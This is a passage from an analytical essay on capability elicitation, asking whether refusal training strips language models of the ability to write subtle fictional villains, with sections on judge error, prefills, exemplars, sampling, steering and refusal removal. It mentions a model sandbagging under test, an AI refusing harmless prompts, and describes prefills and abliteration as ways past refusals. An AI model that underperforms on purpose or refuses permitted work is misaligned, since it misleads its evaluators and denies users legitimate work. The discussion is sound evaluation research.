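After the first ten techniques, trying more of the same kind adds little evidence. However many the tester tries, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33. That is 1.74 bits, a little over half of what Kaur's good procedure gave with one failure. Kaur similarly argues that if a model sandbags by following a single policy whenever it detects a test, that policy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

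The failure of a technique that avoids the shared cause provides much more evidence. Suppose the tester adds a twenty-first technique that has a 50% chance of exposing the ability whether or not the shared cause is present. If it fails too, the ratio doubles to about 6.7 and the probability of loss rises to 87%. Twenty more techniques of the old kind would have raised the ratio only from 3.327 to 3.333.

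Safety engineers face the same problem with backup systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) shows that when two safety barriers are individually reliable, even a small chance of a common cause can account for most of the chance that both fail. Engineers often measure this dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes. The beta factor remains the default model in industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). In the villain example, each technique misses a latent ability 79% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The shared cause accounts for 0.30 of that 0.79, so the beta factor is 0.38.

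*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this model to AI systems that check other AI systems. If a system and its reviewer each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If components they share make both miss the same faults, and these are more than 1% of all faults, one reviewer without those components catches more than any number of reviewers with them.

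The 30% chance of a shared cause in the villain example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 5% chance, twenty failures give a ratio of about 20 and a 95% probability of loss. To be 99% sure of a loss, the tester would have to argue that the chance of a shared cause is below 1%. That would be hard to defend when refusal training is a known possible cause and the same judge evaluates every story.

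The example also assumes that the shared cause blocks the techniques completely. If it only cuts each technique's chance of success from 30% to 5%, twenty failures give a ratio of about 9, and forty give about 26. So more attempts of the same kind are worth making if refusal pressure only makes good villains rarer, but not if it makes them impossible to reach.

Finally, the example assumed that the base model had the ability. Without that assumption, the 77% is only the probability that the finished model lacks the ability, and it is split between having lost it and never having had it. If the tester considered these equally likely at the start, each ends up at about 38%.

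### Judging success in fiction

The arithmetic so far counts every story as a success or a failure, but stories vary by degree, so the tester has to choose where success begins. For example, Jun and colleagues' decoding method brought Qwen3-8B's average fidelity in immoral scenes to about 14, which would count as a success with a threshold of 10 but not 20.

A high threshold lowers *q*₁, because a technique that often produces a middling manipulator may almost never produce a brilliant one. If the threshold is above anything the base model ever wrote, *q*₁ is zero and the failures are no evidence of loss. The tester should therefore set the threshold according to what the base model could do, before reading the finished model's stories.

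Testers can avoid a threshold by comparing average scores with and without a technique. But failing to find a significant improvement doesn't show that there was none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers name in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. Suppose a tester decides that 0.3 is the smallest improvement that matters on Moral RolePlay's scale, and exemplars raise the average villain score by 0.1, with a margin of error of 0.4 either way. This isn't a significant improvement, but the true effect could be as large as 0.5. With a margin of 0.1, the same increase would rule out an improvement of 0.3.

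The judge can also make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. If θ is the true success rate, the rate the tester should expect to see is:

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the judge in the twenty-technique example rejects every bad villain but accepts only half of the good ones. Each technique's chance of a recorded success then falls from 30% to 15%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of loss after twenty independent failures falls from about 1,250 to about 26.

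A judge's errors also make it harder to test whether an ability is absent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a statistical test's threshold to account for those errors. With this judge, a true success rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, so ruling out that rate takes 119 straight failures instead of 59.

Both calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always mistakes a courteous threat for weak villainy, it will reject every well-written Maeve, whichever technique produced her. The judge is then a shared cause of the failures, and trying more techniques can't correct for it.

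A judge can also be too generous. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had an AI judge and human readers rate 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while the readers' average was 3.27. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge and the readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise (1 is perfect agreement). The experiment used only one open-source judge, so others may do better. A judge like this one would approve a villain whether or not the model had the ability, making *q*₁ and *q*₀ almost equal. It also couldn't detect an improvement, because its scores would already be at the maximum.

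Testers can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human ones. In one example, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-labelled answers would give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. The comparison works only if the human readers agree on what is good.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgments of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality, while the general readers preferred the AI's. Agreement on quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that such differences are meaningful because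 what counts as good writing depends on the reader. Trained readers could therefore judge all twenty stories about Maeve to be failures while general readers judged several to be successes, so whether the stories supported loss would depend on which group read them.

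## What prefills, exemplars, sampling and steering can reach

Prefills, exemplars, repeated sampling and steering remove different obstacles, so a tester has to interpret the failure of each one separately.

### Prefills

A language model generates each word based on everything before it, including its own answer so far, so it has to continue from a prefill such as "Maeve smiled and let him finish."

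A prefill can get past a refusal because refusals usually come at the start of an answer, and a model is unlikely to apologize partway through a scene. If a model declines to write a villain when asked but writes a good one after six words of prefill, it already had the ability. The Maeve scene is different because Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it without refusing. A prefill might still help there by setting the tone, but that is harder than getting past a refusal.

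The shorter the prefill, the more a success shows about the model's ability. A model that turns six words into a subtle scene has come up with the scheme and the dialogue itself, while one that needs a page of finished dialogue may only be continuing what it was given. To tell the difference, testers can judge only the text after the prefill and repeat the test with shorter and shorter prefills.

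When a prefill fails, the model may have started well and then drifted. As its own words outnumber the prefill, a scene that begins slyly may slide back into insults by the second page. An average score for the whole scene hides this. If the tester scores each page separately and the first page is good, the model can write the character at least briefly. To learn whether the villainy causes the drift, the tester would also need a comparison, such as a prefill in the voice of a dry, harmless comic character. If that voice fades just as fast, the drift comes mostly from the model's difficulty holding any unusual tone.

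The model may also detect that the prefilled opening isn't its own. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why this is plausible. A model trained to predict text usually has an estimate of its next word partway through its computation, so an inserted word that it would almost never have chosen stands out. Starting a model's answer with agreement is also a common way to trick it into answering harmful requests, so developers probably train models to refuse even after such an opening. According to the essay, some researchers think that models notice inserted words in practice and grow more cautious, but the essay reports this opinion second-hand and doesn't test it on fiction or anything else.

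A prefill may increase the caution it was supposed to bypass if the model notices that the wording isn't its own, so a beautifully written human opening might do worse than a plain one. A tester could check by sampling a few hundred openings from the model and using the slyest as the prefill. If it leads to better scenes than an equally good human opening does, the unfamiliar wording was probably part of the problem. Redwood Research describes a related technique for training data, in which people replace irregular stretches of a model's text so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

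### Exemplars

A request may fail because it doesn't make clear what the tester wants. "Subtle" could mean many things, but a page of dialogue in which a courtier ruins a rival by agreeing with him is hard to misread. Such an exemplar shows the model both the style and the quality expected. It can also counter the model's tendency to make every motive explicit, because the characters in it leave things unsaid.

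If a model writes a good villain when given exemplars in the prompt, this disproves the claim that no input can get it to write one. Unlike fine-tuning, exemplars leave the weights unchanged, so the model must already have been able to write this way given samples to follow. But it may only have copied them. Suppose a courtier in the exemplar praises his rival's caution until the rival misses his chance. If Maeve does exactly this to Erawan in the story the model writes, it may have changed little more than the names.

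The remedy is to test on new plots and characters. Redwood Research similarly notes that a model fine-tuned directly on a test task may simply learn that task, so developers may want less overlap between training and test. For exemplars, the tester can set aside scenes that differ from them in setting, the characters' relationship and the method of manipulation. If the exemplars show flattery at court, a test scene might involve a nurse who cuts a patient off from his family by being endlessly helpful. Readers who don't know which exemplar produced which story can then try to match them, while a program searches for shared phrases. If the readers do no better than chance and the stories are good, copying is an unlikely explanation.

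Running the test with equally well-written exemplars about decent people also helps. If these improve the model's villains just as much, the model needed examples of good prose, not examples of villains in particular.

The more the test scenes differ from the samples, the more likely it is that a failure is due to that difference. A tester can change one thing at a time, first using the same method of manipulation in a new setting and then changing the method. The point where the scores fall shows how far the samples help.

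Poor exemplars can also cause a failure. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) found that a model that writes formal proofs, which a computer can check, performed worse when irrelevant comments were placed before a theorem. An exemplar full of open threats could weaken Maeve in a similar way. Even good human writing may not be the best guide, since, as Redwood Research points out, models sometimes do better with their own methods than by imitating people. A battery should therefore include a second set of exemplars by a different writer.

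### Repeated sampling and temperature

Sampling many answers and keeping the best guards against an unlucky draw, but it helps only if the answers differ, and those of post-trained models often don't. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times. Every answer opened with the same framing, and only the factors it listed varied. A program that grouped the answers by meaning put 98% of them in one group. Across 120 open-ended prompts with eight answers each, the largest group typically held 97%. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that the program compares whole answers, so it may miss substantive differences within a shared template.

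The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less random. If a word has probability *p*, the software replaces it with *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Suppose a model has only three candidates for the first word of Maeve's reply:

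| First word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fool" | 99.0% | 90% | 79.0% | 70.3% |
| "Never" | 1.0% | 9% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| "Dearest" | 0.01% | 1% | 3.9% | 7.4% |

At a temperature of 2, "Dearest" is seven times as likely as before, which could be enough to start a much better scene. But it still ranks last, and would at any temperature, because temperature can flatten or sharpen the differences in probability between words but can't change their order.

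*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a result of this kind for complete answers. In one example, a model gives six possible answers probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, while the target probabilities are 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%. At some temperature, the model's answers are exactly as varied as the target, by a measure based on how often two answers match, but the sixth answer is still the rarest when it should be tied for the most common.

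*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the open OLMo model's continuations, sampled at a temperature of about 1.9, were as varied as those in its training data but were distributed differently.

The theorem applies temperature to whole answers, but chatbot software applies it to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two procedures can give different results. Applying temperature to whole answers is impractical because it would require adding up the adjusted probabilities of every possible answer (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

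Applying temperature to each word in turn preserves the ranking of candidates for the next word, but it can change the ranking of complete stories. Suppose a model begins a story in one of two equally likely ways. The first opening leads to two equally likely stories, so each has a 25% chance overall. The second leads to a favourite story 60% of the time and to each of 400 others 0.1% of the time, so the favourite has a 30% chance overall and ranks first. If the software applies a temperature of 2 to each choice, the 400 rare stories become so much more likely that the favourite's overall chance falls to about 3%, while the two stories from the first opening stay at 25% each and now rank above it.

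So the theorem doesn't show that a good Maeve will stay rare at every setting of a real chatbot. But the procedure doesn't favour good writing, because it raises the chances of unlikely good lines and unlikely nonsense by the same rule.

Raising the temperature word by word can even reduce variety. In another example from Skobelev and colleagues, a model stops immediately 40% of the time and otherwise continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. Two answers match about 16% of the time. As the temperature rises, stopping and continuing become closer to equally likely, and the chance of a match rises towards 25%. Mattei and Loureiro found the same effect in a smaller model with two words.

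According to the theorem, temperature also can't add anything to a model's support, the set of answers with a probability above zero. This doesn't prove that any stories are out of reach for ordinary language models, because they give every word some probability. Their support therefore contains every possible string up to a maximum length, including the best Maeve scene anyone could write.

In practice, the chance of sampling a good scene depends on the total probability of all the good scenes. If that total is ε, the chance of seeing at least one in *M* draws is at most *M*ε, as Skobelev and colleagues note in their discussion of "effective support". If the total is one in a million, 300 draws have at most a 0.03% chance of including a good scene. Some software also discards unlikely words before sampling each word. This shrinks the support itself, and may remove "Dearest" before it can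 be sampled.

### What the temperature experiments show

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested whether raising the temperature restores variety that training has removed. Two models trained on the World Values Survey to answer questions as people from twelve countries would gave less varied answers than real respondents. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the spread was 0.50 of the human spread for a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% and 7.1% of their answers, respectively, and increased the spread to 0.51 and 0.65.

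These results show that the narrowness wasn't caused by always picking the most likely answer. Ziaei tested no temperature above 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the results don't cover what happens when those probabilities are flattened. The answers were also single numbers, which leave much less room for variation than a scene does.

One survey question, closer to the problem of dark fiction, asks on a ten-point scale whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The 70-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o both answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o to state how the answers would be distributed, and then drew from that distribution, the spread returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. So GPT-4o could represent people whose values differ from the approved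 answer, even though it never answered as one of them when asked to play one person at a time.

Ahmed and Elafifi tested a 3-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.5. Its answers were somewhat more diverse, but an AI judge scored their quality 0.81 points lower on a ten-point scale. Choosing an answer from the largest group recovered only 0.17 points, which was within the margin of error, and left quality 0.64 points below that of a single answer at the normal temperature.

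This is a real drawback, but it doesn't settle what a battery of tests would find. Ahmed and Elafifi chose the most typical answer, while a tester looking for a good villain keeps the best one. Sampling at a higher temperature could lower the average quality of the scenes and still give the tester a better best scene, if the judge can recognize it. They also tested only one small model and didn't try other ways of choosing words.

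Sampling settings can make a large difference. Samplers such as min-p keep only the words that are likely enough compared with the top candidate. If the software applies a high temperature first, it flattens the probabilities and lets in words that make no sense. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reversed the order, choosing the candidates at temperature 1 and applying the higher temperature only among them. Min-p and two similar methods then kept their normal quality scores of 4.1 to 4.6 up to a temperature of 3. In the usual order, they scored 1.1 to 1.2 at that temperature. The change helped two common alternatives, top-p and top-k, only partly or not at all. If a model writes gibberish at high temperature, the cause may therefore be the order of these steps rather than the model's inability.

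### Stronger ways to sample

Sampling more from an unchanged prompt may add nothing, even if the model is capable of the task. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, doubling the number of attempts from 32 to 64 solved no additional theorems, but the model kept finding new proofs at each budget when prompts were built around proof skeletons. A tester relying on repeated sampling would have wrongly concluded that the remaining theorems were beyond the model. The equivalent for Maeve would be a set of plot outlines, such as one in which she offers a false alliance and another in which she lets Erawan believe he has caught her out. The tester would then be supplying part of the scheme, so a success would mainly be evidence of how well the model writes dialogue.

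Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling in *Verbalized Sampling* (October 2025). The prompt asks for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, and may ask for unlikely ones. *Verbalized Sampling* suggests that models give a narrow range of answers because the people who rate answers for preference training tend to favour familiar text, which teaches the model to give the most typical answer. Asking for eight scenes with their probabilities calls for a range instead of the single typical scene. A tester could ask for eight ways Maeve might open the conversation and then have the model develop the least likely ones.

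*Creative Priming* (November 2026) compared verbalized sampling with ordinary requests on four commercial models. Verbalized sampling gave more diverse answers than a method in which another model writes creative cues to go with the request. But an AI judge rated its answers below ordinary ones on both GPT models, at 83.2 against 90.6 for GPT-5-nano and 85.2 against 89.7 for GPT-5.4. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that joined diversity with quality, for all four models. If a model needs both a clearer request and a way around its habits, a battery that tries techniques one at a time may fail where a combination would work.

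Asking for variety has limits too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the stories varied in features such as genre, location and imagery. Assistants' stories were generally more varied when the models collected ideas before writing or were asked for several stories at once, but neither method made them as varied as the base models' stories.

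*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model directly, letting it take turns with its post-trained version within a single answer. In a pilot with Llama-3-8B, ten answers from the base model fell into 8.13 distinct groups on average, against 2.58 for the post-trained assistant, but the assistant's answers scored much higher on quality (7.62 against 1.28). The method aims to combine the base model's diversity with the assistant's quality, using a simple rule to choose which model supplies each word. In one version, the base model takes over when its own top candidate has a low probability, a sign that several continuations are plausible. In another, the assistant supplies function words such as "and" and "if", which keep the style coherent.

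The best rule improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest earlier methods that work without retraining. The tests included creative writing, and human ratings supported the result. Few elicitation batteries are likely to include this technique, partly because it needs access to the base model.

However, a success wouldn't settle whether the finished model has lost range. If the pair wrote a good Maeve, the base model might have supplied every sly word and the assistant only the grammar. The success would count against the explanation that the base model never had the ability, but it wouldn't show that the finished model still has it. Ziaei's survey experiment shows the problem. Sending about 5% of the questions to a second model without the survey training raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62, but the first model was no more varied than before. The decoding method of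 Jun and colleagues avoids this problem because both sets of probabilities it compares come from the same weights.

### Steering

Activations are the long lists of numbers in which a model represents the text it is processing. Steering usually works by adding to them:

h′ = h + *a*·v

Here *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model, *v* is a direction associated with a trait, and *a* sets the strength. To find *v*, researchers average the activations over examples that show the trait and subtract the average over examples that don't. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, July 2025) used this method to derive directions for traits including evil and sycophancy, then used the directions to strengthen or weaken those traits.

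Steering targets a default personality that instructions don't override. If it made Maeve subtle, that would be strong evidence of a latent ability, because a single direction that stays the same for every word can't supply her plan or her lines the way a page-long prefill can. Nearly everything in the scene would have to come from the model's own weights.

There is some evidence that steering can weaken a model's habits. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), models took a test that asks for unrelated words, and each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of the output. Steering reduced this repetition, but by less than a method that altered the models' weights.

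A steering failure could just mean that the tester chose the wrong direction. If the examples behind an "evil" direction mostly show open cruelty, adding it will push Maeve towards the shouting match the tester wants to avoid. A direction built from pairs of scenes, one with a charming manipulator and one with a blunt bully, would give a fairer test.

The steering strength is also hard to set. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that adding a fixed amount doesn't account for how strongly the trait is already present. Suppose a scene works best with a trait level of 3. If one prompt starts at 2 and another at 0, adding 1 leaves the second too mild, and adding 3 makes the first a caricature. A tester who uses one strength for every scene will therefore spoil some of them. The choice of layer also matters. In the paper's experiments on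 ten models, steering at a poorly chosen layer had no effect or made the model write nonsense, and the best results came from layers near the middle.

Steering at high strength tends to push the activations outside the range the model met in training, which makes the text repetitive or incoherent. For some traits and models, there may be no strength that changes the character and also keeps the prose coherent. The tester then sees repeated failures from a model that may well be able to write the character.

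A related intervention weakens the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. It could help test for residual refusal pressure, but only if it changed nothing else, and there is good evidence that it does. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, with versions edited to remove refusals. The models made 21,600 predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. The unedited models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of the editing. The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

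The edited Gemma gave slightly lower confidence ratings than the original, while the edited Qwen gave clearly higher ones. Both edited models gave longer justifications and used fewer words of doubt. Qwen followed the task's format exactly as well as before, so a routine format check would have missed the change. Neither model was writing fiction, but longer explanations and less hesitation could easily spoil a character who relies on hints.

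Fafuła also found problems unrelated to refusal. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard and repeat the first run. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not hold in the cleaner test. Someone testing how well a downloaded "uncensored" model writes villains could run into either problem without noticing.

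Editing a model to remove refusal does not guarantee that refusal is gone. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that refusals can remain afterwards, to a degree that varies with the model and the method. If an edited model writes a villain badly, the cause may therefore be refusal training or the edit itself.

A failure after steering is ambiguous in the same way, because steering may have damaged the writing it was supposed to bring out. One way to check is to steer the same scenes in a random direction at the same strength. Suppose steering towards manipulative charm lowers a model's average villain score from 2.5 to 2.1. If the random direction lowers it by about as much, steering itself probably damaged the writing, and the failure isn't evidence that the model can't write Maeve.

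## When refusal training weakens the writing without stopping it

Refusal training can spoil a story even when the model agrees to write it. Suppose a prompt asks for a scene in which Maeve talks her way into Erawan's tower. The model might give her a kinder motive, such as protecting her people. She might feel sudden remorse and confess, or explain her whole plan to the man she is deceiving. The scene might stop just before she reaches the door, or end with a note that manipulation is wrong. A tester who counts refusals would record none, even though refusal training could have caused any of these faults.

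Outright refusals are much easier to spot because nobody would mistake them for weak writing. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts, even on repeated attempts, because a safety filter misclassified them as cyberattack material.

The subtler faults have possible causes other than refusal training. Training for clarity may lead a model to write a villain who announces her plans. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) argues that such training removes the gaps that readers of fiction fill in, which would weaken heroes as well as villains. Scenes can also stop early when there is nothing to refuse. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a fine-tuned model told jokes without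 their punchlines and broke off about one time in three when asked simply for a short story.

Even moralizing is an unreliable sign of refusal pressure. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, ran 24 writing sessions with a Gemini 3 model, half on sensitive subjects such as a serial killer and half on harmless ones such as making breakfast. In every session, the user asked for a hero who realizes that lying was the only way to save the day. The model moralized in 5 of the 12 harmless sessions but in only 1 of the 12 sensitive ones, the reverse of what we would expect if refusal pressure caused the moralizing. With so few sessions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. They suggest that the model wrote more briefly on sensitive subjects, which left less room for commentary, but that brevity could itself be an effect of refusal training.

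### Refusal as a matter of degree

Safety researchers often treat refusal as a matter of degree. The AI judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, and the second level covers answers that hedge or leave out key details. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a category for answers that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of the request.

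A story in which Maeve confesses too early could fit any of these descriptions. But a rater can recognize withholding only by knowing what a full answer would contain, which is fairly easy for a question about chemistry. In a story, the rater can't tell whether the model held back a sly line or couldn't write one.

Hidden refusals occur, but they seem to be a minority. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4%, and failed to comply in 77%. Only a tenth of those failures, or about 8% of all answers, lacked an explicit refusal. In 39% of the failures, the model substituted something else for what the user wanted. In a story, the substitute might be a repentant villain.

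These requests were openly harmful, so a flat refusal was the natural answer, but stories are different. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of real users' story requests, found that models refused about 23% of explicit prompts but only 1.9% of non-explicit ones. Most villain scenes probably belong to the second group, where counting refusals would reveal almost nothing about the effect of refusal training. Any effect on those scenes would have to show up in the writing.

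### How training could reward a softer villain

One way a model could learn to soften its answers is through safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as a replacement for training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1, and another gives it a safety score *s* from 0 to 1. The reward is:

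*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. A mild violation of the safety policy lowers the reward, and a severe one reduces it to zero.

Suppose a faithful Maeve scene gets 0.9 for helpfulness and a softened one gets 0.6. If the safety grader gives the faithful scene 0.5 because the scene is full of deceit, its reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The softened scene, with a perfect safety score, earns 0.6. Training would therefore favour the softened version, although neither scene contains a refusal. The faithful scene earns the higher reward only if its safety score is above two thirds.

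Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the faithful scene should easily beat the softened one. Their test for wrongdoing is whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, and a scene about flattering an imaginary king would not. Both scenes should therefore score 1 for safety, which leaves the faithful one ahead by 0.9 to 0.6. So this mechanism works only if the grader mistakes fictional deceit for real deceit, or if a habit of softening answers to dangerous requests spreads to stories.

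Yuan and colleagues tested neither possibility, but they did show that the training changes answers by degree. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other model's. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful, which Yuan and colleagues call "softer". That is desirable when a user asks for instructions for making explosives, but the same softening could remove the menace from a fictional villain.

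Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote the Maeve scene, comes from a different company, so this exact reward can't explain the scene's shouting match. Yuan and colleagues mention that Anthropic reported a similar preference, for answers that are both helpful and within policy, in an earlier Claude model.

### Accepting a request while registering harm

Refusal pressure could also act while the model writes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of three small open models at two points. At the end of the user's request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the first point usually still resembled those for harmful requests.

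To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering it towards refusal generally left the answer at "No", so the model became more likely to refuse without judging the request more harmful.

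A model might therefore accept the request for Maeve, register it as harmful, and write more cautiously. The effect on the writing is conjecture, because Zhao and colleagues measured refusals and judgments of harm but not writing quality. When they fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. If that signal leads a model to soften its villains, the model could still soften them after it stops refusing.

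*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced the origins of such signals in the open model OLMo-3. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training, but the direction associated with refusal was largely new. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero and hardly affected the model's moral judgments. This makes it less likely that refusal training erases what a model knows about wrongdoing, though judging a manipulative character is a different skill from writing one.

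Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to signs of harm but not to most other moral content. In a Llama model, refusal seemed to respond to moral content more broadly. This difference matters for the most puzzling result in the villain benchmark.

### Why egoists might be harder than they should be

Refusal pressure doesn't obviously explain why scores on Moral RolePlay drop most sharply with the move to egoist characters. If refusal responds mainly to harm, as it does in OLMo-3, a vain courtier who wants a promotion should hardly trigger it.

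The traits that Yi and colleagues assigned to the characters suggest another explanation. Dividing their totals by the 200 characters at each level gives these averages:

| Traits per character | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Villains have nearly twice as many negative traits as egoists and are also malicious. If refusal pressure grew with harmfulness, villains should have scored much lower than egoists, but they scored only slightly lower. The sharpest change from flawed but decent characters to egoists is the loss of nearly all positive traits. A model may do well with decent characters because the Assistant's considerate manner still suits them, and worse with egoists because that manner gets in the way. The cause would then be training to be helpful and pleasant, and removing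 refusals would do little to fix the problem. Four averages can't establish this explanation, but it fits the scores better than a pressure that rises with harm.

Yi and colleagues suspect that guardrails penalize deceit more than aggression. That would also explain the results for the egoists, since many of them manipulate people without meaning to harm them. The explanation also fits the Maeve scene better than a general pressure against harmful content, which should have made her milder.

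The idea is untested, and the differences between models give it little support. Between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, scores dropped by 0.65 for Qwen3-Max and 0.56 for Grok 4, but by only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to the family that Yi and colleagues single out for strong safety alignment.

Models also deceive readily in some harmless settings. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents in a sustainability game misled their neighbours about what they intended to do, more so when the rules explicitly permitted deception. This counts against the idea that refusal training suppresses all deceit, but it doesn't show that the agents could write Maeve, because her flattery takes much more skill than a false announcement.

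A model might also fall back on shouting and threats without any pressure from safety training, because open hostility is easier to write than guile. An angry character can say what she wants, while a schemer has to hide her aims for the whole conversation.

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that playing a malicious character made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after noting the risk in their reasoning. This doesn't show that the models played the character well, because handing over dangerous instructions counts as unsafe compliance whether the villain is wooden or convincing. The result also makes it harder to explain poor dark fiction by refusal alone, since playing a villain apparently weakens refusal in some settings.

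### The same lie with different stakes

A better test would hold the writing task fixed and change only how sensitive the content is. Suppose a host has to hide something from a guest through ten turns of friendly conversation. In one version it is a surprise party, in another a marked deck of cards, and in a third the poison in the guest's cup. Each version needs the same warmth and well-timed changes of subject. Readers could judge the conversation without knowing what the host is hiding, so their feelings about murder wouldn't affect the scores.

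The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Party | Cards | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm triggers refusal pressure | Good | Good | Weak |
| Selfish deceit triggers refusal pressure | Good | Weak | Weak |
| The model can't write concealment | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Training removed only murderous characters | Good | Good | Weak |

The first and last rows are identical, so a weakly written poisoner alone wouldn't rule out a narrow loss of range. But the host's lines could be almost the same in the poison scene as in the party scene. If a model has just written them well for the party, it is hard to argue that it lacks the skill to write them for the poisoning. The party scene is weaker evidence that the model can write the poisoner's private thoughts, because it doesn't call for them.

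Three weak scenes would leave more explanations possible. The model might have lost the ability to write concealment or never had it, or refusal training might be weakening its writing about any deceit, even about a party.

This exact test has only been proposed. In the closest experiment so far, Jun and colleagues changed one part of a character profile at a time. When they gave moral characters immoral goals, Qwen3-235B's average score fell by 12.11 points. Giving immoral characters moral goals raised it by only 0.33 points.

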